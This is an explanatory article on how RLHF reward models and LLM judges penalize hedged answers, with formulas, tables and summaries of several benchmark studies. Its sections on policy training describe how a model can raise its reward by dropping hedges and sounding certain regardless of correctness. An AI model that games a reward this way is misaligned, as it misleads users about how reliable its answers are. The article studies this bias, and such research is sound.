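# How Reward Models Respond to Confident and Hedged Language

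## What does it mean for a reward model to favor confident language?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers train it on human comparisons between answers, then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers have found that many reward models give a lower score to an answer that opens with "I think" than to the same answer without it, whether or not the answer is right. A policy trained on such scores can raise its score by sounding sure, even when it has no grounds for confidence.

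Suppose that someone asks for the capital of Australia. Four replies cover the cases that matter here.

| Reply | Content | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Canberra." | right | plain |
| "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the capital is Canberra." | right | hedged |
| "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the capital is Sydney." | wrong | hedged |
| "The capital is Sydney." | wrong | plain |

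Most people would prefer the first reply and like the last one least, since an error stated confidently gives them no reason to check. A reward model scores each of the four replies, and comparing the scores shows how the opening words affect them when the city is Canberra and when it is Sydney.

Linguists use the term epistemic markers for phrases that show how firmly a speaker stands behind a statement. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) divides them into weakeners, better known as hedges, which express doubt ("I'm not entirely sure"), and strengtheners, which express certainty ("I'm 100% certain"). An answer with no marker is a plain statement. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of an AI agent's answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The participants relied on strengtheners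 nearly 90% of the time and on plain statements about as often, but when they saw a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A reward model can therefore make a policy sound certain by marking down hedges, even if it doesn't reward phrases like "I'm certain".

What counts as a hedge is partly a matter of convention. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle class with plain statements. Their two raters agreed only moderately at first, then fully after rereading the definitions and scoring again. Hedging rates are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different word lists.

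Hedging also differs from abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. A hedged answer still names Canberra or Sydney, so a grader can mark it right or wrong, while "I don't know" gives the grader no answer to mark. OpenAI (2025) makes the same distinction in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, where "I don't know" is for cases with no leading guess and "I think" is for a leading guess that may well be wrong. Hedging and abstention are easy to confuse in practice. When Sadi and colleagues audited their own labels, they recoded 247 replies as abstentions, many of them requests for missing information that both raters had marked as wrong answers. Refusal is different from both hedging and abstention. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may know the answer, and its reply carries no information about its confidence.

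### From comparisons to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs with a preferred and a rejected answer. The reward model then learned to give the preferred answer the higher score. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss that training reduces is

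loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical method for rating competitors from the results of paired contests. It reads the difference between two scores as the log odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scored answer, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. If the reward model puts the preferred answer 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13; if it puts that answer 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13.

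The formula has no term for truth, so the reward model learns about correctness only as far as raters notice it, and it learns anything else that sways them in the same way. Suppose raters see pairs of answers with identical content and choose the plain version 60% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the plain version scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That gap reflects how often raters choose the plain version, which may not match how much better it is. In a talk on truthfulness reported by the technology site The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman raised the related problem that a reward model built on rankings predicts which answer is better but gives no effective signal of how much better.

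In the next stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that (leaving aside an optional term for ordinary text prediction) the policy maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

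where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty restrains the policy, but a small gap in score can still have a large effect. At the exact optimum of this objective, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the plain version over the hedged one by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, that is a factor of about 58. A mild 60–40 tilt among raters would leave a policy that once hedged half the time hedging in fewer than one answer in fifty. Training need not reach the optimum, but it pushes that way.

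Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the starting model. The pairwise loss uses β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's, in place of a reward model's score. A policy trained with DPO can therefore also learn a bias against hedging if the comparisons contain one.

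### Confidence, and whether it is accurate

Judging whether a trained model sounds too confident requires a standard for how confident it should sound. The usual standard is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The method sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

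ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total number of answers. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, the gap for that bin is 0.3. If it gives ten more at 60% confidence and six are right, that bin has no gap, and the ECE over all twenty answers is 0.15. Researchers choose the bins; *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains models to state their confidence, uses ten. Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so one has to check the individual bins.

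A model can also have a low ECE without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model which attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero. In the example above, a model that is right 60% of the time would put "60%" on every answer, so readers could not use the figure to decide which answers to check.

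A second measure, the AUC (often written AUROC), detects this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a model gives three right answers at 90%, 80% and 60% confidence and two wrong ones at 70% and 50%, the right answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The model that always reports 60% gets 0.5, the same as chance. A model can also have a perfect AUC of 1 and still be badly overconfident, for example if it reports 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one, and half its answers are wrong.

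Both measures require a number for confidence, which researchers can get in several ways. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next, so on a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability of the chosen letter. They can also ask the model to state its confidence, as in "73%" or "high", which is called verbalized confidence. A third option is to estimate confidence from the wording of the answer itself, including any hedges. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all three with a fourth signal, how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

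A model can be calibrated on one of these measures of confidence and not on another. On AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for verbalized confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. Neither signal is better in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons disagree, and finds that which signal looks better can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

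Wording is the hardest of the three to score because a word like "probably" has no set numerical value. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) scores such phrases by having three language models rate sentences that contain them from 0 to 100 for how confident they sound, regardless of content. It collects up to 180 ratings per phrase and fits a distribution to them. These ratings come from language models, and people may rate the same phrases differently.

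Sadi and colleagues tested whether models hedge more on wrong answers when they aren't asked to state their confidence. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with a key name removed. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but the wording distinguished right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56.

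An ordinary reward model receives only the finished text, not the policy's token probabilities. It can react to "I think" or "confidence: high", but it can't check whether the wording matches those probabilities.

### The ordering an unbiased reward model should follow

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose a standard for the four replies. Write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and +U for added uncertainty. An unbiased reward model that is capable on the task should satisfy

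r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

In the example, a plain answer of "Canberra" ranks first, followed by a hedged "Canberra", a hedged "Sydney" and a plain "Sydney". OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 ranks outcomes in the same order, with "no answer" between the hedged right answer and the hedged wrong one. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention the ranking.

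A hedge penalty that ignores correctness cannot produce this order. Imagine a reward model that adds 2 points for a right answer and subtracts 1 point for a hedge. Plain Canberra scores 2, hedged Canberra 1, plain Sydney 0 and hedged Sydney −1, so the plain wrong answer outscores the hedged one. A smaller penalty narrows the gap between the two wrong answers but doesn't reverse it. With a larger penalty of 3 points, hedged Canberra drops to −1 and also loses to plain Sydney. A fixed bonus for hedging doesn't work either, because it lifts hedged Canberra above plain Canberra. To produce the full order, a hedge has to lower the score when the answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong. Fein and colleagues tested for this with pairs that differ only in the opening words, and all five of their reward models favored the plain wrong answer over the hedged one.

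The condition about capability matters as much as the inequalities. If a reward model cannot tell right from wrong, it gives Canberra and Sydney the same score whenever the wording is the same. The first and last terms of the chain are then equal, so everything between them must be equal too. Such a model can meet the ordering only trivially, by giving all four replies the same score, and any reaction to hedging, for or against, breaks it. This happened with one of the five, an older reward model built on the DeBERTa network, which performed at chance when it had to pick the correct solution to grade-school math problems.

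It may be reasonable for a reward model to penalize hedging when it cannot detect errors itself. In Sadi and colleagues' data, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, so a hedge is some evidence of an error. That would explain the penalty but not justify it, because a policy trained on the score can remove the hedge without correcting the error.

Most reward models have only partial information about whether an answer is right. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, a the amount by which the plain version should outscore the hedged one if it is right, and b the amount by which the hedged version should outscore the plain one if it is wrong. On average, the hedged version deserves the higher score whenever p is below b/(a + b). If a is 1 and b is 3, the hedged version should score higher for any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right.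 The same calculation applies to a policy choosing how to phrase a guess, which is why OpenAI can rank a confident right answer first and still add that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty. The ranking requires only that a and b not be negative, so it doesn't determine the probability below which an answer should be hedged. When confidence is stated as a number, a proper scoring rule removes the need to choose this threshold, because it gives the highest average score when the number equals the true chance of being right.

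## Do reward models score hedged answers lower than plain ones?

In three published tests, reward models usually scored hedged answers lower than plain ones. The basic method is to give a reward model the same question with responses that differ only in how sure they sound, then compare the scores. Given how an unbiased reward model should rank the responses, the most informative comparisons are between hedged and plain versions of a wrong answer, and between a hedged right answer and a plain wrong one.

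### Opening phrases with no answer attached

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test on a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it 183 question-and-answer pairs, with questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", and varied the openings of the answers using 30 phrases that language models often produce. They then averaged the scores for each class of wording. The table shows these averages alongside how often participants in their reliance study chose to trust the AI agent.

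| Wording | Average reward score | People relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

Plain statements scored 3.2 points above strengtheners such as "I'm 100% certain" and 5.9 points above hedges. On the Bradley–Terry reading, a 3.2-point lead predicts that 96% of raters would choose the plain version, and a 5.9-point lead predicts more than 99%. A policy trained on these scores would do best by dropping both kinds of marker. In that sense, the bias is more against doubt than in favor of emphatic confidence. But the drop from plain statements to strengtheners is more than half the drop from plain statements to hedges, so part of the low score for hedges may come from adding any opening at all. Hedges scored only 2.7 points below strengtheners.

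Zhou and colleagues describe each response in this test as only the marker, such as "I think it's", with no city after it. Their participants also saw only the opening words, so the two columns are comparable. But a response that names no city is neither right nor wrong, so the scores can't show whether the reward model would score a confident "Sydney" higher than a hesitant "Canberra".

Reward models normally learn from complete answers, so it is also unclear what a score for half a sentence means. "The answer is" breaks off before giving an answer. "I don't know, maybe it's", from the researchers' longer list of markers, already reads as admitting to having no answer. A reward model could score a phrase like that low for failing to answer rather than for hedging.

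The averages also combine phrases that people treat very differently. Participants relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I think it's" 44% and "I'm fairly certain it's" 64%. Three class averages can't show whether the reward model's scores rise as gradually as people's reliance does. Zhou and colleagues traced the penalty to the human comparisons used to train the model, but the test shows only that this one model gave low scores to doubtful openings.

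### Confidence scores attached to whole answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used complete answers and expressed confidence as a number. They took prompts and answers from RewardBench, a public test for reward models that pairs a better answer ("chosen") with a worse one ("rejected") for every prompt. They put an instruction before the question asking the model to give its response, then rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the response was accurate or helpful. To the end of the answer they added a line such as "Confidence: 8". The number was chosen at random, from 7 to 10 for high-confidence answers and from 0 to 3 for low-confidence ones, so it carried no information about the quality of an individual answer.

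The experiment had four conditions. The last column of the table uses the ordering from the previous section, with "right" replaced by "chosen" and "wrong" by "rejected".

| Condition | Answers compared | Preference of an unbiased reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen and rejected, without numbers | Chosen |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen with a low number, rejected with a high number | Chosen |
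| Chosen with confidence | The chosen answer twice, with a high and a low number | High number |
| Rejected with confidence | The rejected answer twice, with a high and a low number | Low number |

The main results cover ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an ordinary reward model that outputs a score, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model trained with DPO whose score is the log ratio from the DPO loss. Without confidence numbers, both models distinguished chosen from rejected answers well. When the rejected answer had the higher number, they preferred it far more often than they did without numbers. When the two answers were identical except for the number, they consistently favored the one with the higher number, whether the answer was chosen or rejected.

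Preferring high confidence is correct for a chosen answer but an error for a rejected one, because it rewards a poor answer for sounding sure. Together, the two conditions with identical answers suggest that the models had learned to reward a high confidence score in itself and gave little weight to the answer.

Leng and colleagues found the same preference on rejected answers in Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, a reward model they later tried to correct. They also worked with Mistral-7B-RM, which they trained on a public preference dataset. In an appendix, they tested more reward models, and all of them favored high confidence, though by different margins. They also repeated the test without the instruction that explains the scale. The bias persisted but was subtler, so the main results probably overstate how strongly these models react to a bare "Confidence: 9". This matters for ordinary training,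 where few prompts include a request for a confidence score.

Leng and colleagues compared high confidence numbers with low ones, but not with the same answer without a number, so their experiment can't distinguish a bonus for confidence from a penalty for doubt. Zhou and colleagues' plain statements provided that kind of baseline. The low numbers are also extreme. In one example from the paper, a rejected answer to "How do I detail a car?" gives sensible advice about washing, polishing and waxing, followed by "Confidence: 2". Rating such advice 2 out of 10 amounts to disowning it, which is a stronger signal of doubt than "I think". The advice also isn't false. A rejected answer in RewardBench may only be less helpful than the chosen one, so a reward model that prefers the confident version of a rejected answer isn't always preferring a falsehood.

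### Right and wrong answers with the same hedge

Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers, which let them compare all four replies in the Canberra example. Each response followed one of two templates, "The answer is …" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". The questions came from four benchmarks:

- MMLU, with 13,542 test questions from 57 academic subjects
- GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of a set of grade-school math problems, with 7,468
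- BigBench, with 5,567 from 18 varied tasks
- PlausibleQA, with 738 factual questions whose wrong answers are hard to dismiss

Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They share a training procedure but start from different language models, and one of them led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when the paper appeared. The Allen Institute for AI built the fourth. The fifth, labeled DeBERTa below, is the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested.

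| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer (range over benchmarks) | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (percentage points) | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7–38.9% | 9.4 | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8–10.3% | 30.6 | 0.068 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3–23.9% | 23.1 | 0.182 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6–62.6% | 22.6 | 0.271 |
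| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7–10.0% | 27.1 | 0.350 |

A reward model that followed the ordering would usually score the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain one. Across five models and four benchmarks, this happened more than half the time in only one of the 20 combinations. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on the trivia benchmark PlausibleQA, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher on 62.6% of 738 questions, too far above half to be explained by sampling error. On the math questions, the same model scored the hedged version higher only 5.6% of the time, and Skywork-Llama-8B did so less than 1% of the time.

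Accuracy is how often the reward model scores the right answer above a wrong one. The accuracy column shows how far accuracy falls when only the right answer is hedged. The average drop is 22.6 points, which the paper's main text writes as 22.6%. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the hedged right answer beat the plain wrong one about 44% of the time, which implies about 66% without the hedge. Adding the seven-word hedge therefore reduced the models' correct choices by about a third. In 15 of the 20 results, the plain wrong answer won more often than the hedged right one.

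The loss in accuracy depends on both the penalty for hedging and how far the right answer normally leads the wrong one. If a hedge lowers the score by two points, a right answer that normally leads by five still wins when hedged, and accuracy doesn't change, but one that leads by one point loses. A model with a strong bias against hedging can therefore still have fairly high accuracy. On PlausibleQA, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged right answer over the plain wrong one 66.8% of the time, yet when both versions were wrong, it preferred the plain one more than 90% of the time. A policy trained on its scores would still score higher by leaving out the hedge.

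DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but adding the 9.4 percentage points back to its average gives only about 50% without hedges, no better than guessing. The earlier test's score gap of 5.9 points, if steady, would make the plain version win almost every comparison. With complete answers, DeBERTa scored the plain version of a wrong answer higher between 61% and 73% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The two tests used different questions and hedges, so they aren't directly comparable, but the unfinished responses in the earlier test probably exaggerated the effect.

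A reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a poor guide to how biased it was against hedging. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest accuracy of the five models, at 89.4%, but the second-largest loss from hedging. The much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B scored 69.8% and lost only 3.5 points more.

Favoring hedged answers is more defensible when a reward model can't identify the right answer itself. Fein and colleagues looked for this pattern by splitting the questions according to whether a model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, then comparing its scores for plain and hedged versions of the right answer in each group. On the math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version higher 100% of the time in both groups. On PlausibleQA it did so 98.8% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 87.2% when it had not, a small change in the sensible direction. AllenAI-Llama-8B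 showed a much larger drop on that benchmark, from 84.6% to 23.5%. So a reward model's response to hedging can depend on whether it ranks the unhedged answers correctly, but for most of these models and subjects the dependence was weak or absent.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test, closer to the one by Leng and colleagues. For each question, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the right answer and noted which version scored highest. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the top-scoring label and whether the reward model had picked out the right answer unaided. The correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A well-calibrated reward model would score "high" highest on the questions it gets right and "low" highest on those it gets wrong. The correlations ran from 0.001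 to 0.350, so the top-scoring label was at best a rough guide to whether the model had picked the right answer.

These correlations don't directly measure how strongly a model prefers confident answers, because they would be near zero both for a model that almost always preferred "high" and for one that chose labels haphazardly. The test also uses only right answers, so it can't show how reward models score wrong answers stated confidently. Labels and phrases can produce different results in the same model. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation of the five, yet it lost 27.1 points of accuracy when the right answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure".

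### Doubt or extra words?

A hedge makes an answer longer as well as less certain. "The answer is Canberra" has four words, and the hedged version in the test by Fein and colleagues has eleven. A reward model that penalizes padding could score the hedged version lower for its length alone.

Some of these models do penalize padding. In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues used a language model to lengthen correct math solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the correct solution above an incorrect one 84.9% of the time when the correct one was concise, but 71.0% when it was wordy. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figure fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The researchers suggest that efforts to remove an older bias toward long answers may have gone too far in the newer models.

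Hedged answers probably score lower partly because they express doubt, not only because they are longer. DeBERTa favored wordy solutions, choosing the correct one 83.7% of the time when it was wordy and 49.5% when it was concise, yet it still scored hedged answers below plain ones. The experiment by Leng and colleagues is stronger evidence, because "Confidence: 2" and "Confidence: 9" are equally long and the models still favored the higher number. These results don't show how much of a 20- or 30-point loss comes from the doubt and how much from the seven extra words.

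A simple control would be a seven-word opening that expresses no doubt, such as "Thank you for asking me this question". The closest match in the three tests is Zhou and colleagues' strengtheners, which also scored well below plain statements. But Zhou and colleagues tested only one old model, on unfinished sentences, so their result can't settle the question for newer models.

Fein and colleagues also used only one hedge, a fairly heavy one that combines "I'm not entirely sure" with "I think". The reported losses are for that wording, and a lighter hedge, such as "probably" or "I think" alone, could lead to smaller losses.

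### Longer answers and hedges that nobody inserted

In all three tests the researchers added the marker themselves. The tests by Zhou and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues also used short factual questions, where the opening phrase makes up much of the response. The answers in RewardBench are often longer, but they express confidence as a number at the end. A language model writing freely might give three paragraphs on a treaty and hedge only the date. It might also hedge the claims it is least likely to get right, so a low score could reflect the hedge, an error in the claim or both.

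An appendix by Fein and colleagues comes closer to this situation. They altered the five reward models to weaken their reaction to hedging, then compared the altered versions with the originals on the unedited answers in RewardBench 2. The two versions preferred different answers in 257 cases. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, rated from 1 to 10 how much uncertainty each of these answers expressed. The answers preferred by the original models averaged 2.40, and those preferred by the altered models averaged 3.29.

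The reaction found with a template therefore also affects at least some choices between ordinary answers. The difference is less than one point on a ten-point scale, and the ratings came from a language model. The comparison also excludes every case in which the two versions agreed, so it doesn't measure the penalty for hedging in ordinary answers.

Reward models may also learn to favor hedging, depending on their training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compares reward models that learned to prefer harmful medical or financial advice with a control model. In the control's training data, the preferred answers contained an average of 6.05 hedging words and the rejected ones 4.43, in texts of roughly 100 to 140 tokens. The control still favored harmful answers in 9.5% of the test cases. The paper suggests that this imbalance in hedging may be the reason, since the harmful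 answers in the test set hedged more. This is a conjecture, because the preferred answers in the training data were also longer, and in 41% of the pairs only the preferred answer had an exclamation mark.

The evidence is also limited to reward models that outsiders can examine. The ones named here are open models or the researchers' own, and have at most about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the reward models they use for their chatbots. Those models may have the same bias, or the companies may have corrected it, but we can't determine which from tests on open models.

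A reward model that scores hedged answers lower does not necessarily make a policy more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for 600 steps on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that lost 27.1 points of accuracy in the hedging test. The policy's stated confidence stayed at its starting level and rose only when they added a penalty for long answers. The penalty also lowered accuracy on open-ended trivia questions.

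The experiment tracked stated confidence, so phrases such as "I think" may have become rarer without affecting the result. More generally, the score and the outcome can differ because a test compares answers written by researchers, while training compares answers written by the policy. If the policy almost never opens with "I'm not entirely sure", a penalty for that phrase has little effect on what it learns.

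## Do language models used as judges penalize uncertainty too?

Most LLM judges that researchers have tested penalize hedged answers, though several recent ones do so far less than older ones. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. It replies in words, whereas a reward model returns a number. Developers use judges as a cheap substitute for human raters, so any bias a judge has about tone can pass to the policy, either through the comparisons it labels for a reward model or DPO, or through its grades when they serve directly as the reward.

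### Grading with a reference answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to measure this. Its first part has 2,000 answers to factual questions from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, which people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a strengthener and once with a hedge, using the 20 most common phrases of each kind in the lists from *Relying on the Unreliable*. The researchers checked the new versions by hand and corrected about 2% of them. The judge then saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and replied "Yes" or "No" when asked if the answer was correct.

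A judge that only has to decide whether an answer is correct should give the same verdict whether or not the answer is hedged. A reward model, however, should score a hedged error somewhat higher than an unhedged one.

The table shows how well five judges evaluated GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong. The last column comes from the second part of EMBER, in which the judge picks the correct answer from a pair.

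| Judge | Accuracy on right answers, plain → hedged | Accuracy on wrong answers, plain → hedged | Accuracy on pairs, both plain → right one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 → 47.8% | 46.8 → 87.2% | 77.0 → 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 → 91.8% | 67.9 → 76.2% | 88.5 → 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 → 77.4% | 85.3 → 89.8% | 77.3 → 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7 → 88.5% | 86.5 → 88.5% | 92.9 → 86.3% |
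| GPT-4o | 92.7 → 73.7% | 82.1 → 88.6% | 93.3 → 88.3% |

The first two figures for GPT-4-turbo are averages of the paper's separate results for its two question sets. The main table swaps the two, apparently by mistake, so the text describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favors answers with markers.

Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right answers once they contained a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer. Without hedges, it accepted 95.0% of the right answers and 53.2% of the wrong ones. With hedges, it accepted 47.8% and 12.8%. Hedges made it more likely to answer "No" whether the answer was right or wrong, so its accuracy rose on wrong answers and fell on right ones. Because most of the 1,000 GPT-4 answers were right, its total accuracy fell from 87.5% to 53.9%. If more than about 54% of the answers had been wrong, the same hedges would have raised its total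 accuracy, so total accuracy alone can hide the bias or make it look like better judgment.

Strengtheners lowered the judges' accuracy less than hedges did. On GPT-4's right answers, they lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 4.9 points and GPT-4o's by 1.5. Most of the judges therefore ranked plain statements first, strengtheners second and hedges last, the same order as the OpenAssistant reward model.

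As in the OpenAssistant test, some of the hedges could be read as a failure to answer. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" makes up 10.3% of the hedges and "I don't know" makes up 4.4%. Another 6.7% are "Seems unlikely", which a strict grader might read as denying the claim that follows.

The wording made almost no difference to human judges. Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the questions to nine people, three for each version of the answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on answers with strengtheners and 87.0% on hedged ones, a difference of one verdict in 300. But these judges also had the reference answer and only had to check for a match. Raters who choose the answer they prefer have no reference answer, and *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) found that assertive wording does sway people.

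### Choosing between two answers

In the second part of EMBER, the judge compares two responses. This is closer to what a policy learns from, because training data usually comes from comparisons. There are 823 instructions, each with a correct response and a subtly wrong one, both written by GPT-4o. The judge sees no reference answer. Lee and colleagues showed every pair in both orders because judges often favor whichever response comes first. They also tried all nine combinations of plain, hedged and strengthened wording for the two responses.

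Hedging only the correct response lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 30.2 points, so it chose the wrong response more often than the right one. GPT-4o lost 5.0 points. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested lost 22.6 points on average, so the weaker judges are in the same range as reward models and the stronger ones do better. Hedging only the wrong response raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 94.1%. When both responses contained hedges, its accuracy was 78.9%, close to where it started, which suggests that a hedge hurts a response mainly when the competing one has none. About a fifth of its individual verdicts still changed when both were hedged.

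A model that hedges can lose to a weaker model because the judge penalizes hedging. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses and changed nothing else. That is a drop of about 1.6 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, roughly what a reward model trained on these judgments would learn to subtract for a hedge. A well-calibrated model wouldn't hedge every response, so the loss in practice would be smaller, but it would fall on the responses where the model had expressed uncertainty.

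Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether the format of the judgment matters. They had four open models choose between pairs of chatbot answers, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to sound authoritative and assertive without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer 35.5% of the time when they compared the two side by side, but only 9.0% of the time when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The researchers conclude that separate scores are the safer source of labels.

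That advice may not help with hedging, because their experiment tested making an answer more assertive but not more doubtful. It is also unclear how much of the 35.5% comes from assertiveness, because rewriting the losing answer to be wordier or more flattering switched the verdict almost as often, at 35.2% and 34.9%. A shared cause, such as the polish that o3-mini gives to any text it rewrites, would explain why such different changes produced such similar results. A neutral rewrite would have tested for this.

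Hedged answers do lose marks when a judge scores them one at a time. The first part of EMBER already shows this for yes-or-no grading. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, found it on a five-point scale, with seven language models acting as job interviewers. Each model read hedged and confident versions of the same interview answers. The hedged versions averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28. (The paper describes this as a 25.6% penalty, but the hedged average is about 20% below the confident one.)

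An interviewer may have good reason to value a confident manner, so this is weaker evidence of error than a wrong verdict on a fact. The judges' stated reasons are more informative. In a sample of final hiring decisions, the explanation cited missing detail in 60 of 66 cases with hedged answers and 53 of 66 with confident ones, although the two versions had the same content. A judge's explanations are therefore not a dependable way to find out whether tone affected its scores.

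### Newer judges and reward models

The judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested a later and wider selection, including reward models, on a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. It covers twelve biases, one of them a bias toward assertive answers. For that one, the researchers took pairs of answers that people had ranked and had Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrite both. The better answer became less assertive and the worse one more so. They measured the effect with a bias rate:

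bias rate = (pairs judged correctly before the rewrite and wrongly after it) / (pairs judged correctly before it)

If a judge gets 80 of 100 original pairs right and then gets 8 of those 80 wrong after the rewrite, its bias rate is 10%. The rate leaves out the 20 pairs the judge first got wrong, so that lack of knowledge isn't counted as bias.

| Kind of judge | Bias rate for assertiveness |
|---|---|
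| General-purpose models, prompted to judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 5.9%, Kimi-K2 9.0%, o4-mini 10.3%, DeepSeek-R1 11.6%, Qwen3-8B 17.7%, Qwen2.5-7B 23.3%, GPT-3.5-turbo 35.3% |
| Models fine-tuned to write judgments | JudgeLM-7B 26.3%, Selene-1-Mini-8B 43.8%, Auto-J-13B 45.5%, Prometheus-7B 68.4% |
| Reward models (all 8B) | Skywork-V2-Llama 6.3%, Skywork-V2-Qwen3 7.0%, Tulu-3-RM 18.6%, Llama-Base-RM 20.6%, Llama-Instruct-RM 20.7%, Skywork-Llama-v0.2 21.6%, GRM-Llama3 28.1% |

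The large general-purpose models and the two newest Skywork reward models did best. Fine-tuning a model specifically for judging seems to have made it do worse. Prometheus-7B reversed two thirds of its correct verdicts, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size, reversed less than a quarter.

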